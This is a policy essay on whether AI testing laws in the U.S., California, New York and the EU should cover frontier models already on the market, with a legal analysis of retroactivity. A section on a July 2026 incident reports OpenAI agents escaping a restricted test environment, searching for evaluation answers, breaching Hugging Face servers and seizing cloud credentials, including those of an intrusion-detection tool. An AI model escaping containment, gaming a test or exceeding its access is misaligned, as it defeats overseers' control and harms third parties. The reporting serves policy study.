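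By the same reasoning, Congress could more easily defend making developers pay for injuries caused by their older models than fining them for launching those models untested. Compensation spreads the cost of an injury, which somebody must bear. A fine for a past launch that injured nobody could serve little purpose except deterrence or blame.

*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) shows that even a law meant to compensate workers can be unconstitutionally retroactive. Eastern left the coal business in 1965, but under a 1992 act the government charged it health insurance premiums for more than 1,000 retired miners who had once worked for it. Five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found this unconstitutional but disagreed on why. Four considered it a taking of private property. Justice Anthony Kennedy relied on due process instead, and the four dissenters agreed with him that the Takings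 Clause was the wrong test. Congress therefore risks having an extremely retroactive law struck down, but the decision provides no majority rule for identifying one.

How far back a law reaches also matters. Kennedy and the four justices who found a taking all thought 35 years was too long. The Congressional Research Service reports that laws reaching back a year or two generally raise no serious constitutional concern, and that one appeals court upheld a reach of seven years. Few models, if any, had reached the compute threshold by October 2023, so a law enacted in March 2027 that covered every frontier model released since then would reach back only about three and a half years. Courts would probably give more weight to the law's purpose and the burden it imposed than to the models' age.

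### A fine for the original release

These cases concern immigrants, hospitals and coal companies, so they apply to AI only by analogy. Suppose a developer releases an untested model on September 1, 2026, and Congress passes a testing law on March 1, 2027.

A fine for the September release would be retroactive under both the majority's test in *Vartelas* and Scalia's, because it would attach a new penalty to a lawful act the developer had already completed. Few points in the doctrine are more settled, and a court would refuse to impose the fine unless Congress had clearly authorized it to apply retroactively. A daily penalty could be partly retroactive. If the law charged $1 million for each day the untested model was on offer, counting from September 1, then $181 million of the penalty would be for the 181 days before enactment. Charges for days after the law took effect would be prospective.

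Whether Congress could impose the fine by saying so clearly is less certain. A criminal fine would violate the Ex Post Facto Clause. The latest guidance on civil fines is a January 2026 Supreme Court ruling, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026). The justices unanimously classed restitution under a 1996 statute as criminal punishment, partly because only a convicted defendant owes it and a judge imposes it at sentencing. A civil fine from the Commerce Department would have neither feature, and lower courts have allowed some retroactive civil penalties. The fine could still violate due process, given the Court's doubts in the coal case about using deterrence or blame to justify retroactive liability.

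Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would go further. Thomas favoured a historical understanding that covers coercive penalties for public wrongs "regardless of whether they were nominally criminal or civil", according to *U.S. Supreme Court Holds MVRA Restitution Constitutes Criminal Punishment*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Dechert. It would probably forbid the civil fine too, but only those two justices endorsed it.

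### A duty to test a model still on offer

Now suppose the law forbids companies to keep offering a frontier model after September 1, 2027 unless they have tested it. This duty is almost certainly prospective. The developer can test the model or withdraw it, so its position depends on what it does after enactment, not on a past act it cannot undo. The duty is even more clearly prospective under Scalia's test, because the regulated activity is offering an untested model after the deadline.

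The analogy with the man who stayed in the country is imperfect, because he was already breaking the law and the developer was not. But Congress often sets new conditions for continuing a lawful business, and the trust in Scalia's tax example was lawful too. The developer also has six months after enactment to comply. If the duty took effect overnight and the tests took months, the developer would have a stronger complaint about fair notice, although the law would still regulate future conduct.

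The answer is less clear for a model the developer no longer offers. If the developer withdrew the model in 2026, a duty to test it would depend mostly on the past release, and a court could well call that duty retroactive. The same problem arises with open models once the developer has stopped distributing the weights. The government would have to argue that other people's copies pose a present danger and that the developer is the right party to test them.

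### A duty to report old results

A law that requires a developer to report in 2027 the results of tests it ran in 2025 would probably be prospective, because the duty is to report, and the developer would meet or breach that duty after enactment. President Biden's 2023 reporting duty had the same structure.

Under Story's formula, the developer could argue that the reporting requirement is retroactive because it imposes a new duty in respect to past tests, but this argument is fairly weak. In his *Bowen* concurrence, Scalia quoted a 1946 House report stating that agencies may take account of past transactions "in prescribing rules for the future". A regulator does this when it requires old test results to judge a model still in use. By the same reasoning, the FRONTIER Act's duty to report a newly discovered theft of model weights would probably be prospective even if the theft happened before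 enactment.

The duty would become retroactive if the government used it to punish earlier conduct. A developer that lawfully deleted its test results in 2026 could object to a fine for not keeping them, and one that ran no tests could object to a fine for having nothing to report.

### An order to withdraw a model

Withdrawal is the harshest of these duties for a company, but it is usually prospective. An order that takes effect on June 1 forbids offering the model from then on and leaves earlier sales lawful. Under the *Vartelas* majority's approach, an order could still be retroactive depending on the government's reason for it. Officials who withdrew a model because tests showed it was dangerous would be responding to a present risk, but they would be penalising a completed act if they withdrew a safe model because its developer had skipped a test that no law required in 2026.

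Courts are more likely to question whether the order is reasonable than whether it is prospective. Scalia thought that an agency rule might be arbitrary, and therefore invalid, if it destroyed the value of a substantial investment that a company had made in reliance on the old rule. He wrote only for himself, and the principle limits agencies rather than Congress, but a developer that had spent $1 billion on a model would raise the argument.

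The developer might also seek compensation for a taking of its property. In his *Eastern Enterprises* dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the Takings Clause traditionally protects a specific interest in physical or intellectual property. A model's weights fit that description better than Eastern's duty to pay premiums did. But the developer would keep the weights and might be able to fix the model and offer it again. How a court would weigh these points is uncertain, especially if the ban were permanent.

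Congress could also name a particular model or company in a statute. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish identified people or groups without a trial. But in 2018 an appeals court upheld a law barring federal agencies from using products from the cybersecurity company Kaspersky Lab, because the law's purpose was to protect government computers. A law against one dangerous model would have a similar defence if Congress had evidence of the danger.

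### Prospective laws and existing models

A bill's sponsors can therefore truthfully call it prospective even if it requires tests of every model already on sale. The presumption against retroactivity protects a developer from new penalties for launching a model in 2026, but it doesn't give the developer a right to keep offering that model in 2028 under the 2026 rules. Congress would have to write an exemption into the law to spare existing models from a duty that applies to continued use.

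## How do California, New York and the European Union treat older models?

California requires companies to publish a report when they release a frontier model, but exempts models released before its law took effect. New York will do the same when its law starts on January 1, 2027. Both states still require large companies to cover their older models in a safety framework. In the European Union, general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to meet the same obligations as newer ones.

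### SB 1047 and duties before training

California's first attempt, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), would have imposed its main duties before training started. A developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely "before beginning to initially train a covered model". These duties could hardly have applied to existing models, because their initial training had already finished.

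Other parts of the bill depended less on training. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a ban on releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The ban on use might have applied to an older model that turned out to be dangerous. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a page in an archive of AI laws, describes a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning in the definition of a covered model. Fine-tuning that cost less would not have created a new covered model.

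Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he questioned whether cost and computing power should decide which models the state regulates, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He raised the alternative of evaluating a system's actual risks. Legislators who took that approach would have little reason to treat a model differently because of its release date.

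### SB 53 and the company's framework

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A company that released a frontier model on December 15, 2025 did not have to publish a report on it, but would have had to if it had released the model a month later.

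SB 53 requires a fuller report from large developers, which it defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller developers need only list basic facts such as supported languages and intended uses, and the law's civil penalties don't apply to them.

The framework duty, by contrast, covers older models. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models". The clause has no cut-off date, so a model from 2024 that exceeded the threshold came under it the day the duty took effect. The duty to send the state summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months, also covers frontier models of any age. So does the duty to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering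 it.

In California, an older model needs its own report only after a substantial modification, and the developer largely decides what counts as one. The developer's framework must describe how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A company that defines this narrowly could improve an old model for years without reporting. But if it didn't follow its own definition, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for violating its framework. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal regulator decide what counts as a substantial modification.

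SB 53 may also stop covering older models. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of "frontier model" so that it covers models at the frontier of development. If legislators raised the compute threshold in response, the framework duty would no longer cover models below it.

An earlier California law on training data applies to systems that were already on the market. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used, and it covers systems released on or after January 1, 2022, according to the official digest of SB 53 reproduced in CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The first deadline was January 1, 2026, so a developer could owe documentation on a system it had released four years before. A look-back date suits this duty because a company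 that has kept its records can still describe past training, whereas it can no longer carry out a pre-launch test on a released system.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment rewriting it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The original version would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), moved the start to January 1, 2027. Because of the delay, more models will be released before the law takes effect.

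New York's amended act copies California's wording on release reports and frameworks almost exactly. A model already on sale on January 1, 2027 will therefore need no report unless its developer substantially modifies it, but a large developer's framework must cover it. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

New York adds a registration clause that, like the FRONTIER Act's, covers any frontier model a large developer still runs. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the same start date for this clause. The statement does not have to include test results, and a company that fails to file it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, a tenth of the federal bill's rate.

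The office that administers the act may adopt rules that add reporting or publication requirements if these would promote safety and transparency. The act does not limit such rules to new models, so a future rule could require information about a model that predates the act, within the limits that courts place on retroactive rules.

### Two extra years in the European Union

The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Under Article 111(3), companies that put such models on the market before that date "shall take the necessary steps in order to comply" by August 2, 2027.

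The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these obligations, interprets them. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts. They quote the act's definition of placing a model on the market as "the first making available" in the Union. This definition avoids the ambiguity of "deploy" in the American bills. A model has only one such date, however long it stays on sale. A company that launched a model in the United States in June 2025 and in Europe that September gets no extra time to comply.

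The EU's AI Act requires companies to have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data for each older model by the 2027 deadline. If a model poses a systemic risk, which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the company must also evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. The California and New York laws set no date by which a company must evaluate a model that was already on sale.

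The Commission does not expect a provider to retrain an older model, or make it unlearn material, if this is impossible for actions already taken, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify such cases. This exception concerns training data and copyright, and it doesn't excuse the provider from evaluating the model's current capabilities.

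Providers of older models get only one more year than providers of newer models before the Commission can fine them. Newer models had to comply from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also recall a model from the market.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the act, did not change these dates. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Paragraph 3 of the amended article still gives August 2, 2025 and August 2, 2027, according to EU AI Act's *Article 111*, a page on an unofficial website that consolidates the law. The omnibus added a much shorter deadline elsewhere in the article. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images,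 audio or video, and that were on the market before August 2, 2026, had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the act's rule on marking such content.

The same article contains a true exemption for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Systems put on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless they later undergo "significant changes" in their design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes. The omnibus moved the cut-off for the exemption from August 2, 2026 to the date the postponed rules start, so more systems will qualify.

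### When does a modified model count as new?

In the European Union, whether a modified model counts as new depends on who modifies it. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and treats anything the original provider does to it afterwards, before or after launch, as part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm note, describes further development by the provider as "never a new model".

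An older model can therefore keep its extra time to comply while its provider keeps improving it. If a company launched a model in May 2025 and gave it a major round of reinforcement learning in 2026, the guidelines would still treat the result as the May 2025 model, due to comply in August 2027. A successor built from a new pre-training run would have to comply immediately. Once the obligations apply, the provider of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing it throughout its life, including after each update.

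A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

Suppose the original model took 3×10^25 operations. The threshold is then:

3×10^25 ÷ 3 = 1×10^25

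A software company that adapts the model with 0.9×10^25 operations, or 30 percent of the original, stays below the threshold. If it uses 1.2×10^25, or 40 percent, it becomes the provider of a new model. Because the original model posed a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. The same work by the original provider would not create a new model.

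The software company may not know how much compute the original model took. If it cannot estimate the figure, the guidelines replace the threshold with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations. The smaller modification would then be almost three times the threshold, so the company has good reason to ask for the actual figure. Even a good estimate may not settle a close case, since the Commission accepts errors of up to 30 percent. If the estimate is 3×10^25, the true figure could be anywhere between 2.1×10^25 and 3.9×10^25. The threshold could then be anywhere between 0.7×10^25 and 1.3×10^25, a range that includes both modifications in the example.

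The deadline also depends on when the modified version was released. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that if the original and the modified version both reached the market before August 2, 2025, both have until 2027 to comply, and if both came later, neither gets extra time. The guidelines imply that if the original came out in March 2025 and the software company releases its 40 percent modification in January 2027, the modified version is a new model and must comply at once, seven months before the original. The software company might then need documentation that the original provider does not yet have to supply.

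The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and calls this threshold "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a benefit to businesses, because most fine-tuning will not bring them new obligations. But the threshold is a crude measure of danger, since training a model to stop refusing requests can take very little compute and still make it much riskier. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or risk, and compute is only an indicator of that, so the Commission could arguably treat a dangerous modification as a new model even if it used little compute.

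### What developers have done so far

Companies had begun publishing safety frameworks before any of these laws required them. The legislative findings in SB 53 state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice, but that not all of them reported enough. A framework from 2025 may therefore cover a model from 2024, but not because of SB 53. SB 53 also accepts a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model, as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Some older models may therefore have much the same documentation as newer ones, even though no law required it.

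In Europe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, according to datenschutz notizen's *EU AI Act obligations for general-purpose AI models take effect*. Meta declined, according to the title of PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Signing commits a company to a method of compliance, but it is only weak evidence that the company has evaluated any particular model from before August 2025.

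Withdrawals are even harder to interpret, because a company that retires a 2024 model before August 2027 may be avoiding the cost of compliance or may have a better model to sell.

New York's duties have not started, so developers have no compliance record yet. Once they begin, the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed disclosure statements, but the act does not require the list to name their models. California's first annual report on safety incidents, due from January 1, 2027, must be anonymised and aggregated, so it probably won't show how many incidents involved older models.

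### One older model under all three laws

Suppose a large company trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, released it in California, New York and the EU on June 1, 2025, and keeps it on sale in all three.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2027 for this model |
| Report or evaluation of the model itself | None while it stays unmodified | None while it stays unmodified | Documentation, evaluation and risk reduction |
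| Company-wide duties that cover it | Framework, internal-use summaries, incident reports | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Copyright policy and risk governance |
| The developer substantially modifies it | New report | New report | Same model, same deadline |

The states' exemption from release reports has no end date. The company could sell the June 2025 model in California for ten years without publishing an assessment of it, as long as it did not change the model. Its framework would have to cover the model the whole time, but the company sets its own risk thresholds, and SB 53 sets no deadline for retesting the model. The EU rules impose no requirements on the older model at first, but impose much more later.

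The laws also give the company different incentives to update the model. In California and New York, a substantial improvement ends the exemption, even if its purpose is to make the model safer. In the EU, the company can improve the model as often as it likes without changing the deadline, so a much more capable version could stay on the market until August 2027 before the company had to evaluate it under the act.

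## Should models already in use be exempt?

A law could reasonably spare existing models from procedures that only make sense before a launch. The case for sparing them from all testing is much weaker, especially for the most capable models that developers still run on their own servers. Supporters of an exemption argue that the gravest dangers will come from more capable models, that current models have proved tolerable in use, that people rely on them, that nobody can recall published weights, and that scarce evaluators should spend their time on new models. Each claim has some truth, but most are better reasons for a lighter or later test than for a permanent exemption.

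### Are newer models the main danger?

Many of the people most worried about AI have aimed their proposals at future models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted licences for frontier models, took a similar position that year. A staff member, giving personal opinions, wrote that the group wanted to stop the open-source frontier from advancing but would exempt existing open-source models. The staff member agreed that recalling released models was intractable. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked another company, Nate Soares, co-author of a book on extinction from AI, called the attack a warning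 "to not make them smarter", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

Recent tests show how quickly new models improve on older ones. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in a simulated organisation, found that the best agent's pass rate rose from a fifth of tasks to two thirds within the year. *Bench the Weights* (2026) tests whether agents can repair neural networks by editing their weights directly. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, solved 29 percent of the 42 problems, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released 75 days later, solved 73 percent. If danger grows with ability, one year's new models could add more danger than all earlier models combined.

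But an exemption with a fixed date exempts the best models available on that date. If one had taken effect on November 18, 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra would have been exempt by one day, while a much weaker model released by another company a week later would have needed testing. Newer models would soon have surpassed the exempt one, but it would have been no less dangerous, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 can still do so in 2028.

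Supporters of an exemption can argue that it adds little risk because attackers will move to newer models. This is right if the newer models are just as easy to obtain and misuse. But an attacker doesn't need the best model, only one that is capable enough and easy to misuse. If only new models had to pass a safety test, the exemption would give attackers a reason to prefer old ones. Rapid progress is a good reason to test new models first, but it doesn't show that the old ones are safe.

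### What a clean record shows

Public use exposes a model to far more situations than laboratory testing can. If a model often deleted its users' files or gave them dangerous medical advice, people would notice within weeks. Supporters of an exemption can argue that a formal test would add little to what people have already learned from millions of conversations.

For frequent and visible harms they are probably right. A clean record says much less about rare catastrophes. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a model is harmless or that it has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The model then gets through its first year without one. A harmless model would always do so, and a dangerous one would do so nine times in ten. The official's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous should therefore fall from 50 percent to:

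(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 percent

Few regulators would accept a 10 percent annual risk of catastrophe, and yet a clean year is hardly any evidence against it.

A defender of the record could answer that disasters seldom come without smaller failures first, so a year without near misses is more reassuring than a year without a catastrophe. This is a fair point and a good argument for incident reporting, but it holds only if the company notices near misses and acts on them. It also depends on the model being used in the same way, with the same tools and safeguards, and these often change.

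### How much a model can gain after release

Users and developers can make a model more capable without building a new one. They can give it a web browser, fine-tune it on a particular task, write better prompts, or put it inside a scaffold, which is software that organises the model's work into steps and passes information between them.

The best-known attempt to measure these gains, now three years old, is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). It measures each enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. Most of the enhancements it covers had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training run.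 Toolformer, a small model, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools using about 0.1 percent of its training compute. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken some 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates.

These figures matter for laws that count training operations. Suppose an exempt model took 2×10^26 operations to train and its developer adds 1 percent by fine-tuning. The total rises only to 2.02×10^26, so an official tracking it would see almost no change. But if the fine-tuning improves performance on a task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the model would perform that task like one trained with 10^27 operations.

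Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from other papers' results, without running their own experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often confined to one kind of task, and some techniques made the model up to 100 times more expensive to run. The models studied were far weaker than today's. Developers now build many of these techniques in before launch, which may leave less for users to add.

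Later experiments suggest that models already released can still be improved a good deal. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with only eight hours on a single high-end chip and no outside help. They improved an openly available model's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 percent relative to the baseline, using methods that included letting it retry tasks, rewrite its own prompts and train on its own successes. The exercises came from a competition for high-school students, so the result is better evidence of how little computing power improvement takes than of what the model could attack.

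*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models.

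In UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models also performed better as they used more computing power per attempt, with no plateau. UK AISI found that agents solved about 8 percent of its narrower cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens (fragments of text) per task, and some tasks took up to 50 million. A test that stops earlier would miss those abilities, and an attacker could find them later as computing gets cheaper.

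Changing a model's set-up does not always improve its performance. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tests agents on reusing neuroscience data, found that revised prompts raised scores significantly, but that switching to different agent software made no significant difference for an Opus model and made a GPT model worse. Like Starace's experiment, this one compared set-ups at a single time, so it shows how much a fixed model's performance can change, but not how much users have changed any particular model's performance since its launch. The safest inference is that test results go out of date. That weakens the case for exempting a model because it once passed its developer's own tests, and equally weakens the case for a law that tests new models only once.

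### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

A model can also do harm before it has any public record. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous cyberattack had hit its systems. OpenAI disclosed a few days later that its own models were responsible, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment with restricted internet access. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents turned a software storage tool into a message board, then used a previously unknown flaw in the same tool to get online. To score well on the evaluation, they searched for its answers. At Hugging Face they ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private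 code repositories. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that much of this took only 13 hours.

The agents also broke into OpenAI. On July 19, they used a recently disclosed flaw to take over a machine underlying their test environment, then gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool meant to detect intruders.

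OpenAI had warnings in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's investigation later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when their proper tools failed.

The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which also had a commercial version, and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* names the research model as the main driver. OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives on July 25, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI公布37页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC's coverage. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models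 had also hacked real systems during testing.

Some observers thought the episode less alarming than it sounded. ABC News reported the view that the outcome was unsurprising because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, noted that stories about dangerous models also help OpenAI raise money, because investors take them as evidence that the models are powerful. Both points are reasonable, but the 41 servers belonged to another company, and Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI said anything.

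The incident supports both sides of the debate about exemptions. The most capable and least tested model did most of the damage, as people who worry mainly about new models would expect. However, a rule based on release dates cannot classify a model that was never released. If Congress exempted models "in use" on the day a law passed, the research model would have qualified, although nobody outside OpenAI had tried it. Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model either. Any exemption justified by a record of public use should therefore apply only to models with such a record.

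The version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test lacked the safeguards and classifiers (filters that screen requests and answers) that customers' versions have. Months of safe public use are evidence about the model with those safeguards, but they are little evidence about the same weights without them, which is roughly what a thief would have.

OpenAI said on November 18 that it now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company also concluded that an isolated environment alone cannot contain highly capable models.

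### Do people's investments justify an exemption?

Businesses build products on particular models, writing prompts for them, checking for their mistakes and training staff to use them. Losing a model overnight is disruptive, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. A developer also has a claim to an exemption, because it spent its money when no testing law existed.

Most models, however, would stay available during testing, and officials could often restrict a model partially instead of ordering its withdrawal. Customers already have no guarantee that a model will remain available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. A company that can retire a model for commercial reasons has a weak case for arguing that a safety test would be too disruptive for its customers.

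The better version of the argument for an exemption is that testing creates uncertainty. A hospital may hesitate to build anything on an untested model if a test could lead to the model's withdrawal. Long notice and a published deadline would remove much of that worry, and so would a rule that restrictions must be as narrow as the danger allows. An exemption would remove all of it, but would leave the most widely used models unexamined. Their wide use is also a reason to test them, because a hidden fault in a model that a thousand hospitals use can do more harm than the same fault in a model that nobody has adopted yet.

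### Hosted models and downloadable weights

The argument so far mostly concerns hosted models, which run on computers that the developer or its partners control. If a test finds a danger, the developer can add a filter, remove a tool, limit access or switch the model off. When a model's weights can be downloaded, the people who hold copies make those decisions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once the weights are public.

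Nobody can recall released weights. That is a reason not to require recall, but it doesn't settle whether released models should be tested. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at its launch, and officials needed no permission to run the weights. The government can therefore test open models itself, with very little work from the developer.

The results would still be useful. If evaluators find that an open model can exploit a certain class of software flaw, companies can patch those flaws first. If they find that the model gives real help with a pathogen, firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders more strictly. Cloud companies that offer the model as a service can restrict it on their own machines, even though they can't reach private copies. And the developer will have a harder time defending the release of a stronger successor.

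Open models also reduce what officials gain by restricting hosted ones. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Suppose a developer launches a hosted model in January and the government orders it off the market in December because of its general hacking ability. Attackers could probably have downloaded an equivalent model starting sometime between May and August. The order would hardly slow them down, but it would inconvenience the hosted model's honest customers.

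This seems to be the strongest argument for exempting older hosted models, and supporters of exemption rarely make it. It applies to skills that open models have matched, but not to dangerous abilities that open models lack or to problems with the hosted model's own conduct, such as a habit of breaking into systems to finish a task. Evaluators would have to test the model to find out which case applies.

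Congress would also need to choose the cut-off date for an open-weights exemption carefully. If it exempted every model published before the law took effect, a developer unsure of passing the test could publish its weights the week before. Congress could later correct that mistake for a hosted model, but not for one whose weights were already public. A cut-off on the day the bill was introduced would leave developers much less time to do this.

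### Are there enough evaluators?

Few people can test a frontier model properly, so testing models already in use leaves them less time for new ones. A regulator with a single team should usually assign it to the unreleased model, because finding a problem before release can still prevent the harm.

The backlog of existing models would be small, though. By May 2026, CAISI had completed about four times as many evaluations as there are models above the compute threshold, by Epoch AI's projection. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because some evaluations were not full examinations of frontier models and developers offer each model in several versions. Still, they suggest that testing existing models would take the centre months, not decades. The UK government already has its institute test leading systems before and after deployment.

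Testing older models also makes new models' results easier to interpret. A score of 60 percent means little until evaluators know what earlier models scored under the same conditions, which is why *CoworkerBench* ran six earlier models on its tasks alongside eleven current ones. Much of this testing is automated, so most of the cost of adding an older model is for computing. Some tests need human volunteers or long attacks by experts, and the shortage of these people is a good reason to be selective about which older models to include.

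### Chemicals, drugs, devices and power plants

Congress has faced the same choice several times when writing safety laws, and it has often exempted products already in use. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but it let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without review. To order tests on one of them, the agency first needed evidence of a possible unreasonable risk or of large-scale exposure, and it often couldn't get that evidence without the tests. Over nearly four decades, it required testing of only about 200 of these chemicals and restricted five. In 1991 a court threw out most of its ban on asbestos. Congress amended the law in 2016 to make the agency rank existing chemicals by risk and evaluate the riskiest. In 2024 the EPA banned the one form of asbestos that American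 companies were still importing.

Drug law, by contrast, applied a new requirement to products already in use. From 1938 companies had to show that a new drug was safe, and in 1962 Congress also required proof that it worked. After a two-year grace period, the second requirement also applied to drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked panels of the National Academy of Sciences to examine them. By 1984 the agency had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still pending. Doctors had prescribed these drugs for years, yet nearly a third did not do what their makers promised. This is evidence against treating long use as a substitute for testing, although the review concerned effectiveness, and a useless drug is harder to notice than a poisonous one. The review was also very slow, and ten years after the law passed, a federal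 court had to order the FDA to speed it up.

The exemption for medical devices spread to products that did not exist when Congress wrote it. Under a 1976 law, devices already on sale could stay on the market until the FDA called for evidence about them. A company could then sell a new device by showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to an old one. The Supreme Court noted in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing such a claim, compared with 1,200 on a full review. Companies could also claim equivalence to a device that had itself been cleared this way, so the chain could continue for decades. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the FDA had cleared 228 submissions for devices in the highest risk class by this route in five years. The FDA also cleared all-metal artificial hips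 this way. In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled one line after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received its implants.

AI companies could make the same argument with better grounds than most, because version 5.2 of a model is much like version 5.1. But if a law exempted every version "equivalent" to an existing model, the exemption might pass from each version to the next indefinitely, even if the tenth version bore little resemblance to the first.

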